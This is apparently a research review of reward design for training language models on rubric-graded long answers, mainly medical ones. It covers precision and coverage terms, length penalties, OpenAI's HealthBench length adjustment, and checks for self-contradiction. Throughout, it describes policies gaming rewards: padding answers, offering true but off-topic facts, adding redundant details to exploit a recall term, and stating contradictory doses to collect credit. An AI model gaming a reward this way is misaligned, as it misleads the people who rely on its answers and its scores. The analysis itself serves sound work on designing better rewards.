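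The reverse problem also remains. A sentence that only repeats the car-accident patient's own account gets a full point from the criterion that requires it, so FORK would probably count the sentence as necessary. Four sentences on separate warning signs might share one point. The criteria's weights affect only the coverage term, not these credits.

Ryu and colleagues tested FORK's necessity verdicts on 40 answers with 723 units in total. They removed units one at a time, starting with those that FORK judged unnecessary, and coverage hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. Because the test uses coverage as its standard, it shows that FORK can find units that add little to rubric coverage, but not whether a patient would miss them.

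Necessity is also hard for graders to judge. On these 40 answers, the researchers compared candidate training graders with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The grader they chose, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a correlation of only 0.534 with the majority when it judged directly whether each unit was necessary, compared with 0.703 on factual correctness and 0.760 on FORK's own task of setting a threshold from the credits. This supports FORK's indirect procedure, which replaces a vague question with one that the grader answers more reliably. A weaker grader could be a serious problem, since GPT-OSS-20B reached only 0.350 on correctness.

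One remedy for the unlisted content is partial credit. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to describe videos. They break each caption into claims, check these against the video, and match the supported ones with claims from a reference caption that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote. If a caption makes $C$ claims, of which the video supports $S$ and the reference matches $M$, its precision is

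$$P = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S - M)}{C}$$

If six of a caption's ten claims match the reference, two are true but unlisted, and two are false, the caption scores 0.7. FORK's approach would give it 0.6, and FActScore's would give it 0.8. Half credit makes a true but unlisted detail worth less than a listed one without treating it as an error.

Unlisted details can also count towards recall, but only up to the number of reference claims that the caption missed. Gao and colleagues found that without this cap, the model could exploit the recall term by adding correct but redundant details. The full reward weights precision at 0.7 and recall at 0.3, and subtracts a length penalty.

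*MetaRubric* (2026) handles unlisted claims differently. Its grader scores each criterion separately, then rates how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole. An unsupported claim affects this rating even if no criterion covers it, and a true claim isn't penalized for falling outside the criteria. Separate ratings for relevance and concision address padding. For medical answers, half credit or this kind of check might keep the question about the baby's age, but neither is likely to remove padding as thoroughly as FORK does.

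### Precision without enough coverage

Precision can't replace coverage as the whole reward, because an answer with only one correct and needed sentence has a precision of 1. Averaging the two measures still favors short answers too much. If that one sentence covers 5% of the rubric, the average is 0.53, while the untrained medical model's typical answer, with 46.6% precision and 22.6% coverage, would get 0.35. The harmonic mean scores the typical answer higher, at about 0.30 compared with 0.10 for the single sentence.

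Ryu and colleagues trained a model with the plain average to see how much this matters. Precision rose to 55.3, two points above FORK with $\beta = 1$, but coverage reached only 26.2, compared with 32.5 for FORK. The policy gained less than half as much coverage as it did under the harmonic mean, though it didn't collapse to one-sentence answers. Weighting coverage heavily didn't help either, since coverage (35.5) and precision (43.6) were both lower with $\beta = 2$ than with $\beta = 1.25$.

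Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested a reward for factual precision alone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. A checker extracts the claims from each answer and searches the web for evidence. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$ in total, the full reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

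where $b$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six tests, with wins against the original model.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
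| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper, rewarding precision alone leads to short answers, yet here the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The formula may partly explain this. Because of the 1 in the denominator, an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine scores 0.9, so the precision term discourages very short answers. A model trained to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers did lose detail. Its precision rose to 55.9%, but its number of supported claims fell to 17.5.

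The problem with the precision-only run was relevance. In an early experiment, a model that was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and offered many correct facts about immigration law. A true statement about an easier topic counts as much toward precision as one about the question. Adding the reward for detail made this worse, and the win rate fell to 36.9% even though both factual measures improved. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but weighting detail more heavily pushed it below 50% again.

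These results support including necessity in the definition of precision. Under FORK, the facts about immigration law would earn no credit unless a criterion required them. Chen and colleagues have no rubric, so they rely on an overall comparison, much like the preference reward above.

The video experiments show a milder conflict between precision and recall. A version of the caption reward with only the precision term raised precision on the DREAM-1K test from 31.4 to 43.1 but lowered recall from 38.8 to 34.6. The recall-only version raised recall to 39.9 and also improved precision, to 36.4. A reward for coverage doesn't have to fill answers with errors if it credits only claims that pass a check. The full reward, which used both terms, had the best precision, 48.2, but its recall of 36.3 was still slightly below the original 38.8.

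### When a source limits the answer

Precision is easier to measure when every claim can be checked against one document. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Recall is the share of claims in the conversation that appear in the note. Precision is the share of claims in the note that the conversation supports. The reward is ten times the F1 score.

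On conversations similar to the training data, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a different set of conversations not used in training, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and its choices were about evenly split on factual accuracy.

In principle, however, a model could exploit this reward by copying out the whole conversation. The resulting note would contain every claim in the conversation and no unsupported ones, so it would score close to 10. Precision here measures whether the source supports a claim, not whether the doctor needs it. The experiment was short, with 800 training conversations and at most three passes through them, and the model already tended strongly to produce ordinary notes. A longer run might drift towards transcripts unless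 the reward also measured which claims belong in a note.

For chest X-ray reports, an F1 reward can cover even less of the text. A program called CheXpert extracts diagnoses from each report, and the F1 score can be calculated using only those labels. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that training with this reward repeatedly collapsed early. Scores varied widely between reports on the same image, which may have made the updates unstable. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reached a good clinical F1 score of 0.514 with an F1-only reward, but the wording was not much like that of radiologists' reports. It scored 0.046 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared four-word sequences. A second phase of training added a reward for similar wording, which doubled the BLEU-4 score to 0.097 and left the clinical score at 0.516. An F1 reward constrains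 only what it counts, which here was diagnoses, so the sentences around them could take almost any form.

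## What do length penalties fix, and what do they break?

A precision term requires a grader to judge every sentence, whereas counting characters takes almost no computation. Evaluators and developers can use length counts in three ways. An evaluator can correct a published score for answer length. A developer can subtract a length term from the training reward, so that the policy learns to be brief. A developer can also cap the response, which stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence. Correcting the score leaves the model unchanged, at least until developers start tuning their systems to the corrected score.

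### Correcting a published score

The 2024 paper *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects for length in pairwise comparisons, where a language model judge chooses between the tested model's answer and a baseline's. It uses regression to estimate how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts how often the tested model would win if both answers were equally long. A rubric scores each answer on its own, so correcting its scores for length requires a fixed standard length instead.

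OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses 2,000 characters as that standard for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' requests. If $s$ is the score on a scale of 0 to 100 and $L$ is the length of the final answer in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(L - 2000)$$

OpenAI estimated $c$ by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. For HealthBench Professional, $c$ is 0.00294 points per character, or 1.47 points per 500 characters. Each of the other tests has its own rate.

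| Test | Points per 500 characters | Effect on a 1,000-character answer | Effect on a 4,400-character answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | +2.9 | −7.1 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | +6.0 | −14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | +7.8 | −18.8 |

The rule also adds points to answers shorter than 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Hard, a 4,100-character answer loses about 16 points, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score of 31.4.

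Applied literally, the formula also gives an empty response 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-5.3 Instant, an older OpenAI model, gets 20.2 for answering the questions. This hardly matters for published scores, because nobody submits empty responses, but it would matter a lot if someone used the formula as a training reward.

### What the correction does to comparisons

OpenAI reports each adjusted score next to the unadjusted one and the average length, so readers can see how much of an improvement comes from brevity. The table compares GPT-5.5 Instant with two models that replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

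| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Average characters | 1,922 | 1,514 | 1,567 |
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 21.3 | 27.1 | 24.9 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 22.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| Average characters | 1,794 | 1,450 | 1,523 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 40.7 | 56.6 | 46.8 |
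| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 38.4 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Average characters | 2,775 | 2,894 | 2,920 |

On HealthBench, Sol scores 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant before length adjustment and 3.6 points higher after it, so two thirds of the reported gain comes from writing less. Luna scores 0.2 points lower than GPT-5.5 Instant before the adjustment and 1.9 points higher after it. On HealthBench Professional, where response lengths are similar, the adjustment changes Sol's gain by only 0.3 points.

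It seems reasonable to call Luna's result an improvement, since it earns nearly the same credit with 355 fewer characters. But we need the unadjusted scores to know whether the model improved at answering health questions or gave equally good answers more briefly. Differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight in any case. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised that model's HealthBench values 19 days after publication because of a misconfiguration.

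The correction becomes much less believable for very long answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained medical policy's answers average 11,700 characters, and its coverage on HealthBench is 32.1, up from 26.6 before training. At OpenAI's HealthBench rate, answers of that length lose 58 points, which leaves −26. The untrained model's answers average 3,000 characters, so it would keep about 21. The adjustment therefore puts the untrained model ahead, and judging by the physicians' criteria, this ranking is better than the unadjusted one.

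OpenAI's deduction may be too large for long answers. When the same paper halved the response limit, the trained policy's answers became 4,900 characters shorter and lost 1.7 points of coverage, or about 0.17 points per 500 characters. OpenAI deducts 2.99 points per 500 characters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from separately trained policies and the second from models at several verbosity settings. Still, a gap this large suggests that extra text adds less to the score as answers grow, which a linear deduction can't reflect. The correction is most trustworthy near 1,450 to 2,920 characters, the range of average answer lengths for the models in OpenAI's table.

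### Asking the same model for more detail

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and published the slopes in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, is in Chinese. Physicians wrote a rubric for each question, and an answer's score is the share of rubric points it earns. An answer with a safety-critical error, such as an altered laboratory value, scores zero.

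The researchers asked two models 406 of the open-ended questions in three ways, requesting a concise but complete interpretation, an interpretation, and a detailed interpretation. From the concise request to the detailed one, the median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max. Scores rose with length in both models. The table gives the score increase per 1,000 characters, in points out of 100, with 95% intervals.

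| | Scenarios that state the clinical question | Laboratory reports without a stated problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

The average is 5.8 points. At that rate, asking for detail instead of concision raises the score by 8 to 10 points, while only 1.1 points separate the models ranked second, third and fourth on the scenarios that state a question. A leaderboard that lets each model choose its own length therefore partly ranks models by how long their answers are by default.

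OpenAI's rate for HealthBench is almost the same, at 6.0 points per 1,000 characters. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

Zhao and colleagues warn that their slope combines the effects of length and content, because a model asked for detail also changes what it includes. For example, many of their criteria require the answer to name the guideline behind a conclusion, which the ordinary prompt doesn't request. A request for detail may lead the model to add such references, which help a doctor check the advice. The same problem affects OpenAI's estimate. If some of the extra text at the verbose setting is valuable, a correction based on the whole slope removes credit the longer answer deserved.

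They then adjusted the scores of all ten models they tested, again in both directions. The ranking on laboratory reports didn't change. On the scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 44.2 to 45.6. Because the slope comes from only two models, whose own slopes on these scenarios differ by almost a factor of two, they treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis and say that the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length. That seems the right way to use it. A ranking is more credible if it stays the same after the adjustment, and if it changes, the answers need a closer look.

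Their method improves on OpenAI's in two ways. It sets the standard length at the median for each type of question, which is 1,151 characters for the scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. Also, an answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is.

### A system that writes to the formula

When a test penalizes length, developers have a reason to make answers whatever length scores best. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system from the company TietAI that does this openly. The system passes each case through several existing models, without training any, to gather evidence, reason about it, write the answer and check it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested it on the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional.

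They first looked at how MDIA's scores varied with length. Answers below 2,000 characters averaged 47 points, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 71. If these are scores before the deduction, the longest of the three ranges is best on content. But an answer of 4,500 characters loses 7.4 points and one of 2,500 loses 1.5, so the adjusted averages are about 64 and 67, and the middle range wins. (These are different questions, so the low average for short answers doesn't prove that shortening an answer by itself costs 20 points.)

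Cruz and Rey-Blanco set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and had the checking model trim anything above 3,000. Their instructions listed what to remove, such as preambles and transitional filler, and what to keep, such as doses, time windows and warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score, graded by GPT-5.4, rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

The paper describes the length adjustment only as a deduction beyond 2,000 characters and doesn't mention the bonus for shorter answers. It attributes the gain to a smaller length penalty, which implies that the scores include the penalty, although its scoring formula leaves it out. If the scores do include it, the shorter answers lost about 4.7 fewer points to the penalty but scored only 1.1 points higher overall, so their content score must have fallen by about 3.6 points.

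A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the shorter version lower, at 65.9 compared with 67.7. (A footnote reverses the two figures, but the abstract and the results table agree that the shorter version scored lower.) The reported sampling error of a score is about 2.3 points, so neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

It is unclear whether this counts as gaming. A good editor would give the same instructions to cut filler and keep the doses, and a busy clinician probably benefits from an answer that is a third shorter. In that sense the penalty worked as intended. However, MDIA seems to have dropped some content that the rubric rewarded, and OpenAI's formula determined how much was worth dropping for brevity. That formula is based on how scores vary with verbosity, not on how much clinicians mind reading another 500 characters. Clinicians could judge whether the trade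 was a good one by comparing the two versions of each answer without knowing about the formula.

### Putting a price on length in training

A length penalty in training changes what the policy learns to write. Suppose the reward is coverage minus a fixed penalty per character, set at OpenAI's HealthBench rate of about 0.00006 on a scale where full coverage is 1. A 120-character sentence then incurs a penalty of about 0.007. In the car-accident rubric, describing whiplash adds 0.030, so the sentence is worth including only if its chance of matching a criterion worth that much is above 24%. Without the penalty, any chance above zero would be enough.

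The same per-character penalty has different effects on different rubrics. In a rubric with 30 equal criteria, each is worth 0.033, so the policy can add up to about 560 characters to satisfy one before the penalty exceeds the gain. With seven or eight criteria, the limit is about 2,200 characters. A penalty that suits RubricHub's long medical rubrics would therefore barely restrain a policy trained on short ones.

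Even a small length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, because its group comparison magnifies small differences between otherwise equal responses. If eight responses satisfy the same criteria and one is 100 characters shorter, the update favours that one over the other seven, however small the penalty. That is what the developer wants when the responses are equally good, but responses that satisfy the same criteria can differ in quality. Ties are also common with all-or-nothing rewards. The single-group version of ProRubric produced them on about two thirds of prompts. Adding a length penalty there would mean that length alone determined the update on those prompts, including ones where every response had failed.

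A length penalty can also give very short answers a bonus. If OpenAI's formula were used as the reward, a 2,000-character answer would have to earn 12% of the points on HealthBench, or 16% on HealthBench Hard, to outscore a blank answer. A policy could then raise its reward by writing less and less on questions it usually gets wrong. Applying the deduction only beyond 2,000 characters removes the incentive to go below that length. Another safeguard, used in Med Evidence Bench, is to make no length adjustment once an answer has failed a critical criterion.

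These consequences are predictions, because none of the rubric-training experiments described so far compares the same reward with and without a per-character length penalty. Gao and colleagues' caption reward combines a length penalty with precision and recall, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the length penalty starts only at 4,096 tokens, and answers after training probably average between 2,300 and 2,900 tokens. If the count covers only the visible answer, most responses never reached that threshold, which would explain why the penalty did so little to stop them from growing.

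### What a cap does

Unlike a penalty that increases with length, a cap gives the policy no incentive to be brief until its answers approach the limit. It restricts how long answers can get, but below the limit the incentive to lengthen them remains. The answers from Ryu and colleagues' policy grew nearly to their limit.

Lowering the cap shortens answers, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that this did not restore their appropriateness. A lower cap gives the policy no information about which sentences to cut.

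How the limit is enforced also matters. If generation stops at the limit, the answer loses its ending, which may include the advice on when to seek help. An additive reward still credits everything before the cutoff, so the policy may lose little reward by leaving answers unfinished. MDIA instead uses a checking model to shorten a complete draft, with instructions to preserve the warning signs. This requires an extra model call, but the checking model processes the whole answer before cutting anything.

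### The same price for a warning and for padding

All three tools count characters regardless of content. A sentence telling a parent to seek urgent care if a feverish baby is under three months old and a sentence on the history of thermometers might each have 120 characters. At the HealthBench rate, each lowers the score by 0.7 points. If a criterion rewards the warning, including it adds much more than that. If no criterion does, the reward treats the two sentences the same, and the policy learns to leave out both.

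Under a pure coverage reward, an answer can include material the rubric doesn't list without lowering its score. A length penalty creates the opposite fault. Unlisted material always lowers the score, so answers leave out whatever the rubric's author left out. Unit-level precision has the same weakness when it uses the rubric to decide what is necessary, but it can at least score a false sentence differently from a true one.

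Character count is also a poor measure of how much effort an answer takes to read. "Twice a day" has eleven characters and the prescriber's abbreviation "bid" has three, so a policy under a strict length penalty could write "bid", which a doctor will understand but a parent may not. A short paragraph full of abbreviations might take longer to read than a longer one in plain words.

OpenAI's own rates are evidence against using one length penalty for every test. For every 500 characters, OpenAI deducts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. This may be because adding text does little to satisfy the Consensus criteria, which cover matters such as whether the answer refers an emergency clearly enough. It may also be because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on Consensus and have little left to gain. In either case, the benefit of extra length depends heavily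 on the criteria, so a developer who copies a rate from one test to another may penalize length far too much or too little.

The standard length has the same problem. A complete discharge letter might need 4,000 characters, which would lose it 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional. A question about a single dose might need only 200, yet a 1,500-character answer that is mostly padding would still earn a small bonus. Part of this unfairness cancels out when every model answers the same questions, because they all face the same mix of letters and doses. But a model that leaves out half the letter still gets a smaller length penalty than one that writes all of it.

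A developer could give each prompt its own standard length, perhaps taken from a good reference answer. In a published score, that would stop long tasks from looking like failures. In GRPO, it would change nothing if the penalty is linear in length, because the standard is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. It would help only if the penalty started at the standard length, so that a policy could write a full letter without penalty and lose reward only for what it added beyond that.

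## Can a grader tell when an answer contradicts itself?

A grader could identify a sentence that reverses earlier advice, which a length penalty cannot do. But a grader that checks criteria one at a time will miss the contradiction. The answer discussed earlier recommends ibuprofen under one heading and, under another, tells the patient to stop taking it before an operation. If the rubric has one criterion for naming a painkiller and another for the warning, the grader gives full credit because both claims are present and no criterion covers whether the patient can follow both pieces of advice.

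### What counts as a contradiction

*Beyond Correctness* gives its grader a detailed test. The grader must point to two passages that meet all of these conditions:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They assume the same conditions, time and way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
- The response still asserts both at the end, without withdrawing one or offering it as a mere alternative.

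Most of the examples below come from those instructions, in shortened form. The withdrawn answer is invented.

| Response | Contradiction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution, then gives x = 5 as the final answer | yes | Both values still stand |
| "x = 3. No, I dropped a sign, so x = 5." | no | The response withdraws the first value |
| Dates a bronze vessel as "possibly late Shang" but doesn't rule out early Western Zhou, the next period | no | The response expresses uncertainty |
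| Places an object on the observer's left and on a pictured person's right | no | The viewpoints differ |

A single wrong answer doesn't count as a contradiction, however wrong it is. If a response wavers in its visible working ("wait, let me reconsider"), the grader labels this as leaked reasoning instead.

Other definitions are looser. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with planted faults, has an assistant call something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true, so they would not be a contradiction under the test above. Accuracy figures from different benchmarks therefore partly measure different tasks.

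Even with a detailed definition, graders find contradictions hard to judge. *Beyond Correctness* compared five models' judgments with human labels on 2,500 responses, in most cases both with and without the relevant image. F1 scores ranged from 56.1% to 62.5% for contradictions and from 90.2% to 95.3% for leaked reasoning. One model, Hy3, found 69.8% of the contradictions that people had marked, but only 48.8% of its flags were correct. The sample deliberately included many faulty responses and many on which graders had disagreed, so it was harder to judge than ordinary text.

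### One verdict on the whole text

The simplest check is to add a criterion, "contains no internal contradictions", that the grader applies to the whole response. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how well recent models make this judgment. One of its test sets, ContraDoc, consists of news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts. According to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 449 of the documents contain a planted contradiction and 442 don't, and the documents average about 37 sentences. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, missed 31% of the contradictions and flagged 13% of the clean documents.

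GPT-6 Sol caught some kinds of contradiction much more often than others. It caught 93% of those made by inserting a new statement, but only 53% of those made by replacing an existing one. It caught 90% of those involving a negation or a number and 40% of those involving a perspective or an emotion. A response that names two causes or two doses to collect credit would probably state both outright, so a grader may catch such contradictions at a higher rate than the overall figure.

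Step-by-step reasoning was harder to check. On a second test set, ROSCOE, GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of the faulty chains of reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on faulty and clean texts and would be 50% for guessing, was 84% on arithmetic problems but 48% to 61% on the other three sources. ROSCOE's labels also cover incoherent reasoning, so some of the missed faults may not be strict contradictions.

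A better prompt might help, because Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt for each kind of error and didn't ask for an explanation. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts to trust. Across all the kinds of error tested, it reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of the cases it got wrong.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. GPT-6 Sol checked 1,646 texts for contradictions for $4.48. At that rate, checking all 153,600 responses from a medical training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would cost about $420, if the texts were of similar length. A small classifier from Perplexity would check them for about $2.50, but it missed 45% of the contradictions in ContraDoc.

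A bare yes or no also gives a developer nothing to check. Tan and colleagues therefore make the model name the inconsistent sentences. They delete those sentences, ask again about the shortened document and repeat until the model finds no more. A final request then filters the list. With two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, this improved the choice of sentences but did not clearly improve the yes-or-no verdict. The researchers also score precision, because a model that names every sentence is certain to include the right one. Without that score, the detector would have the same incentive to list everything as the policy it is supposed to check.

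### Testing claims in pairs

A finer check splits the response into claims and tests each pair for contradiction. The test can use a suitably prompted language model or an entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it or does neither.

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) found that a language model detected contradictions well when it compared pairs of sentences. They had a model write a short description of a person or thing, then write a second version of each sentence, and asked a detector whether the two versions conflicted. One pair gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's birth year as 1955 and 1960, though he was born in 1957. On descriptions written by ChatGPT, the detector's F1 was around 80% with ChatGPT and reached 86.5% with GPT-4. It did best when it had to explain its reasoning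 first.

This task is easier than checking a finished answer because both sentences fill the same place in the text and so concern the same fact. Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different parts of a text to future work. In a finished answer, the checker doesn't know in advance which claims belong together. If it tests all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that it flags a clean answer with $n$ claims at least once is

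$$1 - (1-f)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

| Claims | Pairs | False alarms per clean answer, f = 1% | Clean answers flagged, f = 1% | Clean answers flagged, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 36% | 4% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.9 | 85% | 17% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12.3 | nearly all | 71% |

A test that is right about 99% of harmless pairs of claims would still flag most clean answers with 20 claims. To flag only 5% of those answers, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless pair in about 3,700.

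Grouping the claims first reduces the number of pairs to compare. If 20 claims fall into five groups of four, only 30 pairs remain, and a checker with a 1% false-alarm rate per pair would flag 26% of clean answers instead of 85%. The false-alarm rate may rise, however, because claims within a group resemble each other more. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to check long stories written by language models. Its checker scans a story for passages that might conflict, in five categories such as the timeline or factual details, then compares the passages in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction.

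Each group must contain claims about the same subject. A group for each drug would bring the two statements about ibuprofen together, while a group for each section would separate them. The stories provide some support for this approach, because the number of contradictions in them grew roughly in proportion to length, while the number of pairs of claims grows with the square of length. Each new claim apparently conflicts with only a few of the others, so most pairs aren't worth testing.

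Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. Suppose an answer tells a patient to take two 500 mg tablets at a time, to take them four times a day, and never to exceed 3,000 mg a day. Any two of these instructions are compatible, but following the first two means taking 4,000 mg a day, which breaks the third. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are trained to reason before answering, so a reasoning model given the whole text may catch contradictions that pairwise tests miss.

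### Grading only the final position

A grader can also record what the response tells the reader to do for each decision that matters, then compare only that record with the rubric, without searching for contradictions. In the bicarbonate example, the grader would record the dose recommended for the first four hours as 150 mEq, 780 mEq, both or neither, and "both" would earn nothing. Some graders already fill in a form like this for short factual questions. Extending it to long answers requires one step per decision, whereas searching for contradictions requires one per pair of claims.

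The grader has to record every recommendation the response doesn't retract, not just the last one. Otherwise a response could recommend 780 mEq in the middle and 150 mEq at the end and still get full credit, and a reader who stopped halfway would see only the dangerous dose. Conflicts on points that no criterion covers would go unnoticed, but they wouldn't earn credit either.

### What false alarms do to a penalty

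In the earlier example of two possible causes, 60% and 40% likely, a penalty of $v$ points deterred asserting both if $v$ times the chance of detection exceeded 2. False alarms weaken the penalty because consistent answers lose points too. If the grader flags a share $h$ of contradictory answers and a share $a$ of clean ones, the condition becomes

$$(h - a)\,v > 2$$

The table applies this to three checks. The first uses GPT-6 Sol's results on ContraDoc. The other two assume 20 claims and a test that catches 80% of contradictory pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. They also assume that any grouping keeps the conflicting claims together.

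| Check | Contradictory answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | Penalty needed for a 5-point criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole text | 69% | 13% | 3.6 points |
| All 190 pairs | 97% | 85% | 17 points |
| 30 pairs within groups | 85% | 26% | 3.4 points |

Testing all pairs catches the most contradictions but is the worst basis for a single penalty, since it flags nearly everything.

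Penalizing every flagged pair would create a different problem, because each new claim adds more false alarms than the one before. If 1% of pairs are falsely flagged, the 21st claim in an answer adds 20 pairs and so 0.2 false alarms on average, while the 51st adds 0.5. The policy would learn to write less even if it never contradicted itself. If the shorter answers were better, researchers might wrongly credit the consistency check.

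Genuine contradictions also seem to be fairly rare. *Beyond Correctness* used questions chosen to provoke faults, and an average of 2.7% of responses contained a contradiction across its 25 pairs of model settings. If 3% of answers are contradictory and the grader performs as GPT-6 Sol did on ContraDoc, about six out of seven answers it flags will contain no contradiction.

Systematic errors would do more harm in training than random ones. Suppose the grader often mistakes conditional advice for a contradiction, for example "under three months, go to hospital; over three months, watch and wait". The policy would then learn to drop one of the cases, and the answer would be worse for parents whose child fits that case.

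### A grader that kept its verdict when the criterion was reversed

All these checks depend on the grader following the criterion it receives. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with responses from two models, Gemma and Llama. They had Mistral-7B rewrite criteria to mean the opposite and kept the conversation and response the same, so the verdict should have changed. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

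In most failures, the grader answered "not satisfied" to both versions (82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's). If it tended to do the same with contradictions, the result would depend largely on how the check was worded. The grader would fail most responses if the criterion were "contains no contradictions" and penalise very few if it were "contains a contradiction".

Some of these double refusals may have been correct, because the opposite of a criterion isn't always its exact negation. For example, a response that doesn't mention urgent care satisfies neither "recommends urgent care" nor "advises against urgent care". The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but that may not have removed all such pairs.

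A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the grader gave the right verdict on both responses 37.7% of the time and the wrong verdict on both 17.8% of the time. Coin flips would give 25% for each, so the grader was only slightly better than chance.

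The grader was a small model from an older generation, run at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers more random. Mistral-7B may also have written some faulty test cases. These percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 Sol or to the stronger training graders described earlier. But the test takes little compute, and a developer could run it on their own training grader before relying on a criterion that penalizes contradictions.

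### Deduct points, cancel credit or give zero

Once a grader flags a contradiction, the reward function can deduct a fixed number of points, cancel the credit for the criteria the contradiction affects, or give the whole response a reward of zero.

In the first section, response A to the bicarbonate question recommends the right dose and explains it but omits the rest, while response C satisfies every positive criterion. A new response, D, is the same as C except that it later recommends the full 780 mEq as well. If the grader credits the correct dose and ignores the other one, D also gets full marks. The table shows the average rewards if the grader flags 69% of contradictory answers and 13% of consistent ones.

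| Use of the verdict | A (correct but incomplete) | C (correct and complete) | D (both doses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deduct 4 of the 16 points | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
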